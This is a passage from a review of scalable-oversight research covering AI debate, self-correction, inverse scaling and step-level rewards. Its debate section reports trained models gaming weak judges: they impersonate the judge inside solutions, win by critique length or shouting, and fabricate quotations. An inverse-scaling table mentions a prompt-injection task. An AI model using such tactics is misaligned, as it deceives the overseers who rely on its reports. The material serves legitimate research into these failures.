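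Khan's team had turned to stories hidden from the judge only after debate failed on other tasks. They first tried to improve a model's answers on several sets of questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. A co-author later explained that judges weaker than GPT-4 made no progress, and that when GPT-4 was both debater and judge, the transcript seemed mostly to add noise. The co-author did not consider these failures strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on these tasks before moving to QuALITY.

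The co-author also described a further test of debate, which could be run once a stronger generation of models existed. Those models would debate before a GPT-4 judge with access to the same information, on tasks where they did much better than GPT-4. If the judge's answers still did not improve, the co-author would think less of the method. Researchers seldom report a negative result with this much information about roughly how deeply they explored and which experiment would settle more.

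### Debaters trained by self-play

Best-of-N selection can only choose among speeches a model already tends to write. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) instead trained the model to debate. It started from Llama 3 8B, a small model with eight billion weights, and again used QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. At each turn the debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the program played both debates to the end. Training then made the debater more likely to write the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer.

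They also trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo. Before training, it agreed with a consultant 72 per cent of the time, although the consultant was wrong in half the cases. Agreeing this readily makes consultancy look less effective than it could be, so they trained the judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments, which brought its stated confidence closer to its accuracy.

Training the debater raised its win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 per cent and raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The gain in accuracy was small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Training a consultant to be more persuasive did not make the judge more accurate.

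To find out why debate did better, the team compared it with three kinds of consultancy:

| What the judge sees | Judge right |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, scored separately and then compared | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points that debate gained over a single consultant came from the judge hearing a case for each answer, with no exchange between the two sides. Single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, helped the judge as much as two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that refutation did not yet seem to play a role in the judge's decisions. This casts some doubt on the 2018 proposal, which relied on debaters exposing each other's errors.

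Training with an opponent did improve how the debaters argued, though. The trained debater quoted about twice as much of the story as it had before training, while the trained consultant quoted 70 per cent less and repeated itself. Debaters that won with the trained judge also won when a different, untrained model judged them (correlation 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultants had probably learned tricks that worked on one judge.

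### Judges who can see the whole problem

A judge who cannot read the story depends entirely on what the debaters reveal, so almost any honest quotation helps. People who supervise an AI system will often have all the material but be unable to assess it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested this situation. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the paper reproduced the benefit of debate on reading comprehension but not on other kinds of task. In mathematics, coding and logic, where weaker judges could see the whole problem, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank or vanished.

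Because one team ran these comparisons across several kinds of task, the result is better evidence about the importance of hidden information than a comparison between laboratories would be. It also gave some support to Khan's abandoned experiments, since a more systematic search also found little gain without hidden information.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the condition that determines whether debate helps. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer argued alone. Neither model had to defend an answer it thought wrong, so the baseline was stronger than the usual consultancy, in which half the consultants must mislead.

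The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The team scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

| Task | Debaters; judge | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain from debate, points | Judge did its own checking, baseline / debate |
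|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B; Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B; Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B; gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro; Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6; Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |

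The difference in problem-solving ability does not explain the pattern. Among the coding pairs, the one with the widest gap between debater and judge gained nothing, and the one with the narrowest gap gained most. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped under two conditions:

- The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution.
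- The judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. The judges in the two failed pairings often just summarised what the critic had said.

The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself. The smaller gpt-oss model usually did so when there was only a proposer, but usually did not when there was also a critic.

When debate did help, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

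These findings come close to the test that Khan's co-author had wanted, and debate passed it on the strongest models, although Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, not with the judge solving the problem alone. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so it is unclear from this experiment whether either condition alone would be enough. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the best coding result from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because the baseline improved.

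The critic in this experiment had also never received a reward for winning. In the successful pairings, the judge's accuracy was within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge was largely following the critic, which is safe only while the critic has no incentive to mislead.

### Critics that learn to exploit the judge

The 2018 proposal was a training method, and training rewards the critic for winning. This risks reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. In debate, the reward comes from a judge, so a model can hack it by exploiting the judge's false beliefs.

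Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh, emphatic language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In a longer version that gave the critic the final turn, the critic sometimes agreed with a solution at first and turned against it at the end, when the proposer could no longer answer. The proposer still improved, presumably because correct solutions were still the most likely to survive the attack.

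Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think the set-up was partly responsible for this outcome. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, and Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an artificial handicap. Their own experiment, at Google DeepMind, used harder mathematics problems and a stronger model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved about 67 per cent of the problems by itself and that the team never updated. Training went as follows:

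1. The model, in the role of Alice, writes a solution to a problem.
2. Another copy, in the role of Bob, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward r is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r.
5. A reinforcement-learning step makes the better-rewarded solutions and critiques more likely.

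The baseline had Alice and the judge but no Bob. The team also trained a third version with the correct answers as the reward, to find out how much better the model could become. When training with a judge, the team used those answers only to measure accuracy.

Without a critic, the model, Alice, quickly learned to fool the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic and approved the solution. Such text appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions after 30 per cent of training, and in almost all of them after 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

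With Bob in the game, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without him and 77.3 per cent with the correct answers as the reward. Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the accuracy lost by using the weak judge. The team considers the difference in peaks modest and gives more weight to the fact that accuracy with debate stayed near its peak instead of declining. This stability is useful because developers cannot tell when to stop training if nobody knows the correct answers.

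In early runs without a word limit, the critic, Bob, wrote longer and longer critiques, their length swayed the judge, and Bob won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. This failure is at least easy to notice without knowing the answers, because a critic should not win every time when some of the solutions are right.

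Even the successful runs did not make Bob honest. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, but its reward depended on Alice losing, and it learned to quibble whichever prompt it had. The team also gave Bob the correct verdicts and rewarded it for persuading the judge of them, which it learned only slowly. Bob could recognise wrong solutions well enough when trained just for that, but it lacked a way to convince a weak judge that was hard to persuade.

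In another experiment the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict. Bob then fabricated quotations from Alice's solution and wrote objections in capital letters, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, accuracy rose almost to that of the standard judge without rebuttals. Rebuttals did not improve Elasky's verdicts, so they may matter mostly in training, or only to judges too weak to check a critique themselves.

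Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Gould, Martin and colleagues, which used best-of-N selection instead of training, found that a critic helped but that optimising it added little. Kenton's preliminary runs with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline. The two results may be compatible, since selection does not expose the judge to the new tricks that models learn in training, and a fixed critic may work well until the solver learns to evade it.

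A related dispute concerns what makes a judge easy to exploit. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics against eight different judges, without debate, and found that how much the models exploited a judge depended on how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones. One judge accepted 57 per cent of a model's answers before training and 91 per cent afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 33 to 25 per cent.

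In the two comparisons that Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over the model it judged failed sooner, which is the opposite of what the gap in ability would predict. But the twelve combinations were too few to show whether the judge's quality or the gap sets the limit, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. The answer matters for overseeing systems beyond human ability. If the judge's quality sets the limit, better judges would help even as the gap grows, but if the gap does, every new generation of models makes the problem worse.

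### People with mistaken beliefs

Debate was originally meant to help people, although model judges are convenient. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human and model judges on ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. For each subject, they wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of at most 100 words each, and had no text hidden from the judges.

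About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the subject. For instance, someone who thinks that no supersonic airliner ever flew will tend to choose the wrong statement about American policy on these aircraft. The judges picked a statement before the debate and again after it, so the team could see who changed their mind and in which direction.

The five experiments had 507 participants in total. In the one that produced the main result, the share of judges who were right rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it (p = 0.028). Those percentages fit a group of 92, with 38 right before and 53 after. A single adviser did not help the consultancy group, in which 51.3 per cent were right before and 48.8 per cent after.

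The contrast between the groups is weaker than it looks, partly because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more mistakes to correct. Its nine-point lead over the consultancy group after the intervention could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. An accuracy of 57.6 per cent on two-option questions is also not far above guessing. The experiment is decent evidence that people can learn something from a debate, but only weakly suggests that they learn more from it than from a consultant.

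The same debates did not consistently help model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, no better than guessing. The strongest judges had little room to improve because they could already answer most of the questions correctly.

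Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold the mistaken beliefs, to make them more like the human participants. Given this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 per cent. The models may only have been following the instruction, so these figures are a poor guide to how models would correct their own errors.

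### Scale, optimisation and the choice of task

Larger models made debate possible. Anthropic's 2023 models could not keep up several rounds, and GPT-4 repeated itself. In Khan's tournament, the underlying model affected a debater's persuasiveness more than any method of selecting or rewriting its arguments, and stronger judges gained more from debate relative to consultancy. Elasky's three successes came from the three most capable pairings. The judge's scale seems to matter as much as the debaters', because a weak judge cannot check even a correct objection.

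Scale does not explain the improvement between 2023 and 2024 very well, however, because GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo belong to the same generation. Human judges were right 78 per cent of the time after GPT-4 debates in Michael's experiment and 88 per cent after GPT-4-Turbo debates in Khan's, while accuracy after consultancy barely differed (80 and 78 per cent). The comparison is rough because the judges, the questions and the length of the debates also changed. But the most likely cause of the improvement is the effort Khan's team put into tuning its prompts to win debates and choosing each argument from sixteen candidates. Michael and colleagues had suspected that their own prompt was at fault, and they were probably right to leave the question open.

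Optimisation has produced further progress less reliably. Self-play training added 4 points to the judge's accuracy in Arnesen's experiment, and debate added 2 points to the solver's peak accuracy in Kenton's. But optimisation also taught consultants to mislead and unrestricted critics to win by length or bluster. More training strengthens whatever behaviour the judge rewards, so the result depends on the rules and the quality of the judge.

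The choice of task has probably affected debate's results the most. When the stories were hidden from Khan's model judges, they scored 22 points higher with debate than with consultancy. When judges could see the whole problem, the gains ranged from nothing to about 16 points, the latter on a different measure used by Elasky, and appeared only with strong critics and careful judges. Researchers would have overestimated debate if they had tried it only on QuALITY, and dismissed it if they had tried it only on visible problems with 2024 models.

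### The early doubts that survive

Some objections to debate from before 2023 have weakened. Language models can now debate well enough to test the method, and persuasive debaters do not automatically defeat honest ones.

The 2022 finding that excerpts help a judge but written arguments add nothing has held up better. Khan's model judges likewise did best with quotations alone. Arnesen's judges gained almost as much from two separate speeches as from a debate, and Elasky's got almost all of their gain from one critique. So the experiments support giving a judge two opposed sources, or a solution and an independent criticism of it. They offer little support for the longer exchange that the 2018 theory requires, in which each reply narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it. The main exception is Kenton's result with a weakened judge.

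The two questions that Leike and colleagues raised in 2018, about claims that are hard to check and about very persuasive debaters, are still open. Nearly all the successes so far involve marked quotations, programs, puzzle grids or mathematical answers, which can be checked. Carro's experiment is the closest to an ordinary factual dispute, and its evidence that debate has an advantage over consultancy is weak. The mathematics experiments suggest that a critic trained to win will exploit a weaker judge unless prevented. Carro's debaters were not trained to persuade their human judges, so that study cannot show whether people would resist such a critic better.

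These experiments have not tested obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. Elasky and colleagues say that the theory of such arguments does not apply directly to their short exchanges, and Arnesen and colleagues do not rule out that stronger models will find them. The word limits leave little room for one anyway. Khan's debaters had 150 words per turn and Kenton's critic had at most 150 in all, while Barnes and Christiano's recipe for such an argument soon produces hundreds of claims. A debate about a large piece of software or a scientific study would need far more words than these limits allow, but longer critiques let Kenton's critic exploit its judge.

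## Self-correction and tasks on which larger models did worse

In self-correction, a model answers a question, criticises its own answer and writes a new one. Debate uses a separate critic, but self-correction needs no second model and no human reviewer, so it would be very cheap if it worked. Its success has depended on the size of the model and, even more, on how its developers trained it. On a separate set of tasks, larger language models did worse than smaller ones until someone tried an even larger model.

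### Critiques and model size

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained five OpenAI models of differing capability on human-written critiques. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. After a critique that the setting was a video game, the revised summary mentioned the game.

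People found it harder to fault the larger models' summaries, but the larger models were also better at finding the faults that remained, and this second effect was stronger. The larger models also improved their summaries by revising them, while the smaller ones gained little or nothing. Reviewers who saw eight critiques from the best model found the flaw planted in a deliberately misleading summary 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent without help.

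A team that tried only the small models would have found no benefit from revision. Still, Saunders and colleagues did not claim that larger models would keep doing better. Results on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, were less consistent, and they saw "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend". They also found that critiques might not be worth the computation, since a model did about as well without them by writing eight new summaries and keeping the one it rated best.

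### Instructions to avoid bias

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, reported a threshold in model size for this ability. They tested eight Anthropic models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, all trained further on human preferences. In one typical question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is that nobody can know, and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype.

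When the models got only the question, the larger ones were more biased. The team then added an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and in a fuller version also had the model write out how it would do so before answering. They concluded that the ability to follow such instructions appears at about 22 billion parameters. At 175 billion, the fuller version cut the bias score by 84 per cent, but it could also overcorrect. In a test about admitting students to a law course, the largest model favoured white students by 3 per cent given only the question, and Black students by 7 per cent with the fuller instructions.

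Zhao and colleagues had earlier given similar instructions to a model with 345 million parameters and found no effect. Ganguli and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the size of their own models and their training on human preferences, and possibly to the different test. Both results can be right for the kinds of model tested.

The figure of 22 billion is approximate. The next smaller model had 13 billion parameters, so the change came somewhere between two sizes of one company's models. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) challenges this threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) disputes the larger claim, arguing that models neither recognise moral problems reliably nor make good use of outside feedback about them. Ganguli's models also did not correct themselves in the ordinary sense, because the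 instruction came before the answer and there was no first answer to revise.

### Prompting models to correct their reasoning

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested actual revision. They allowed no feedback from outside the model, such as the output of a computer program or a hint that the answer was wrong. The procedure had three steps:

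1. The model answers a question.
2. A prompt tells it to review the answer and report any problems.
3. Another prompt tells it to answer the question again, using its own review.

The model could go through steps 2 and 3 twice. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge; and a set of 100 factual questions. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets. The other models were tested on only 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA to save money.

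Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues first reproduced them. In those experiments, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the self-correction as soon as the model was right. This is almost certain to help, because the model can't change a correct answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues removed the check, self-correction lowered accuracy.

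| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, mathematics | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
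| GPT-4-Turbo, everyday knowledge | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B, everyday knowledge | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

Several of these losses are too small to mean much. On 200 mathematics questions, GPT-4-Turbo's final score was only three correct answers below its first. The review prompt probably explains part of GPT-3.5's collapse on everyday knowledge, since it told the model to "find problems" with its answer, which suggests that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried three more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. With the best of them, GPT-4-Turbo finished one correct answer below its first score on each test, but Llama 2 still lost about 20 points. Better models lost less accuracy when they revised their answers, but none improved.

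Huang and colleagues also compared two methods with stronger baselines. In the first method, several copies of a model read each other's answers and revised their own. This produced nine answers per question and reached 83.0 per cent on school mathematics, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2 per cent. The second method was self-correction on a task of writing sentences that use 20 to 30 given concepts. An earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised the share of concepts used from 44 to 67 per cent. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the first prompt to state clearly that the text had to include all the concepts, the first attempt scored 81.8 per cent and self-correction lowered it to 75.1.

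"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" reached a verdict that fit its evidence fairly well. The paper tested the strongest models available with several prompts, limited its conclusion to reasoning, and qualified it with "yet". It did not train a model to correct itself, and it encouraged others to look for methods that would work.

### Training a model to correct itself

A year later, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) began by reporting the same failure in a newer model. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash revised its answers to 500 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy dropped from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent.

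Their first attempts to fix the problem through training also failed. They trained the model to imitate examples of successful corrections, but it learned to make few changes or none. It was also worse at correcting its own new mistakes than those in the examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct second answer had a similar result. A model can earn that reward by improving its first answer, but it is easier to learn to give its best answer at once and then repeat it.

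Their own method, SCoRe, makes repetition less attractive. In the first stage, training rewards good second answers and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. Since it can't improve its first answers much, it has to learn to change them. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. The model gains α when it fixes a wrong answer, loses α when it changes a correct answer to a wrong one, and gets no bonus for leaving an answer unchanged.

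| Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong answers made right, share of all problems | Right answers made wrong, share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating synthetic corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a 15.6-point gain in self-correction, because revising lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. As the last two columns show, 14.4 points of the gain came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, and 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. Training mostly taught the model when to leave an answer alone, which Huang and colleagues had called the key to making the method work. On programming problems, a different Gemini model did learn to fix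 more mistakes. The share of all problems it corrected on its second try rose from 7.9 per cent before training to 15.2 per cent afterwards.

SCoRe's benefit over simpler training was smaller than the headline figure. When the team used reinforcement learning on single answers only, the first answer was right 61.8 per cent of the time, 2.6 points below SCoRe's second answer. But revision did improve accuracy more than extra first attempts when the total number of answers was the same. A majority vote over 32 attempts per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while 16 attempts followed by 16 revisions raised it by 10.5.

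This success doesn't make Huang's verdict premature, because Kumar and colleagues trained their models on problems with known answers, information that prompting alone lacks. They also wrote that no major work had shown models correcting themselves through prompting alone. Their training did refute, within a year, the broader reading of the 2023 result that language models could never learn to correct themselves.

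### What reasoning models still miss

Since late 2024, developers have built reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them mostly with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in January 2025 that one model trained this way, R1-Zero, had begun to stop partway through a solution and reconsider it without being given examples of doing so. Models could now correct themselves while working out an answer, without a separate prompt.

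These models are still poor at some kinds of checking. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning while leaving the final answer valid. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, removed a premise from the question, or had a model write a circular argument. They then told nine reasoning models to grade the solutions and gave them examples of how to mark flawed reasoning.

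All nine models solved at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems, but they were worse at recognising damaged solutions as flawed. OpenAI's o1 recognised 25.2 per cent of them, GPT-5 51.6 per cent, and Claude Fable 5, the best model, 83.4 per cent. One damaged solution simply asserted that a boy had 20 toy trucks and cited an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with an equation that it did not contain.

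Sun and colleagues think that the models check whether the answer is right and then overlook flaws in the steps that led to it. To test this, they replaced the internal activity produced by a valid final answer with that produced by an invalid one in four models whose internal workings can be inspected. Many of the models' verdicts flipped.

People recognised 74.5 per cent of the damaged solutions, more than most of the models did. But the comparison somewhat favours people, because they graded only school problems, while the models also graded harder ones, on which the models did worse. People were also close to guessing when a step was missing, so whether some of those steps were needed may have been a matter of judgment. Grading someone else's solution also differs from revising one's own. Still, the experiment suggests that training on final answers can make a model very good at reaching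 the right answer without teaching it to notice when an argument for that answer is bad.

### A prize for tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger models were better at critiquing their own output. In 2022, researchers set out to find tasks on which larger models did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes their contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. They expected such tasks to exist because language models learn to predict human text, and better prediction includes better imitation of human mistakes. The organisers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to make sure that a trend was not peculiar to the models the entrants had used.

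They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes. No entry qualified for a first or second prize, partly because none showed convincingly that the failure would matter in real use. The tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98 per cent of the time. The organisers suggested four causes:

- **Memory overrides the instructions.** Told to redefine π as 462 and give its first digit, a larger model was more likely to answer 3.
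- **The model copies human errors.** Larger models rejected a valid logical inference that people also often get wrong.
- **The model does an easier, similar task.** Asked what a beagle is not, larger models tended to answer "dog".
- **The examples in the prompt mislead it.** If every good bet in the examples had paid off, larger models judged the next bet by its outcome and ignored the odds.

### The same tasks in a larger model

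Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all 11 tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. The numbers are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives an error measure where lower is better.

| Task | What the model must do | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Trend, as they classified it |
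|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation without copying the last example's answer | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Better with size |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Negation QA | Notice the word "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
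| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation differently | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid inference | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that would help answer a question | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Worse with size |
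| Redefine | Use a symbol's new meaning | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Worse with size |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Worse with size |
| Prompt Injection | Ignore commands inside a text to be copied | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Worse with size |

As models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Wei and colleagues speculated that small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor an easier one that resembles it. In their account, medium-sized models do the easier task and get the real one wrong, and large enough models can tell the two apart.

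The recovery was often only partial. The largest model did better than the smallest on Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs, but worse on the other four U-shaped tasks. A small model can also score well by accident. Every correct answer in Modus Tollens is "Yes", so a model that always says yes scores 100 per cent. Of the four stubborn tasks, only Redefine still got worse between the two largest sizes.

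When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, performance on the four remaining tasks no longer fell steadily as models got larger. But the result could depend on which example they used. On Pattern Matching Suppression, the largest model scored 24.4 per cent when the examples varied at random and 0.2 per cent when the team used the same example every time. On Into the Unknown, an example with its reasoning written out raised the largest model's score from 36.7 to 83.4 per cent.

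McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 did well on Into the Unknown, on which PaLM's performance had not recovered, but did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. On Prompt Injection, another task from the contest, models at first improved with size, then got worse once they were good enough at following instructions to obey the ones they were supposed to ignore.

A trend measured over one range of model sizes can reverse outside it, in either direction, so a decline among models of up to 280 billion parameters was weak evidence about how a model with 540 billion would perform. This does not mean that every decline will reverse.

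Researchers continue to find declines. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger open models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9 to 11.3 per cent of the problems in several standard tests. The effect on those problems was large, partly because they were identified by the larger models' failures. Some problems will show such a pattern by chance.

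### Thresholds and the choice of metric

The self-correction Ganguli found at 22 billion parameters and the late recovery on Hindsight Neglect look like examples of abilities that appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and inferred that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If that is right, a larger model might succeed at any task a small model fails.

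Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the suddenness may come from how researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that accuracy and exact match jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. The chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰. As p rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. A small test would probably show no correct answers at first and then an apparent leap, although the model had been improving all along. Schaeffer and colleagues also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing the metric.

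*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes how much the choice of metric explains. It redraws some of Schaeffer's graphs, concludes that they show "no 'evaporation of claimed emergent abilities'", and points to jumps that remain under continuous metrics. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit number has no use for nine correct digits, so the exact score may be the one that matters in practice. The partial score is more useful for deciding whether to continue with a method. If the exact score is zero at every model size but the partial score is rising, the zeros are poor evidence that the method will fail in a larger model.

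Chance in training can also distort a trend. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many small networks to count. Average accuracy fell with size and then rose, as it had on some of the prize tasks. But among successful runs, accuracy improved steadily with size, and only the proportion of successful runs fell and then rose. Developers rarely train a very large model more than once, so they usually can't tell whether a poor result is due to the model's size or an unlucky run.

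The argument about ten-digit answers does not explain the reversals in PaLM, because raising p to the tenth power can make a gradual rise look abrupt but cannot turn it into a fall. Other changes of metric can turn a rise into a fall. Prompt Injection is the only prize-winning task scored with a probability-based measure of error, which can get worse simply because a model becomes more confident in the same wrong answers.

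## Rewarding reasoning steps or only final answers

Kumar's team and DeepSeek, with R1-Zero, rewarded their models for correct final answers. Other researchers have tried rewarding each reasoning step. Between 2022 and 2025, three well-known teams each reached a different conclusion about whether this is worth doing, partly because they used step-level judgments for different purposes.

### Two kinds of training signal

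Suppose a model solves a problem in n written steps, the last of which gives the answer. An outcome-level reward depends only on that answer:

R = 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not

A step-level reward adds up a score for every step, where rᵢ rates step i in light of the steps before it:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to collect when a program can check the answer, but they don't identify which step caused a failure. Step-level rewards give more information, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified. For instance, the plain sum above rewards a model for writing extra steps.

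*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which outcome and step-level rewards disagree. The problem is to find how many masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model worked out that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied six by two to get 12. An outcome reward gives full marks because the answer is right, but a step-level judge would mark down the second step.

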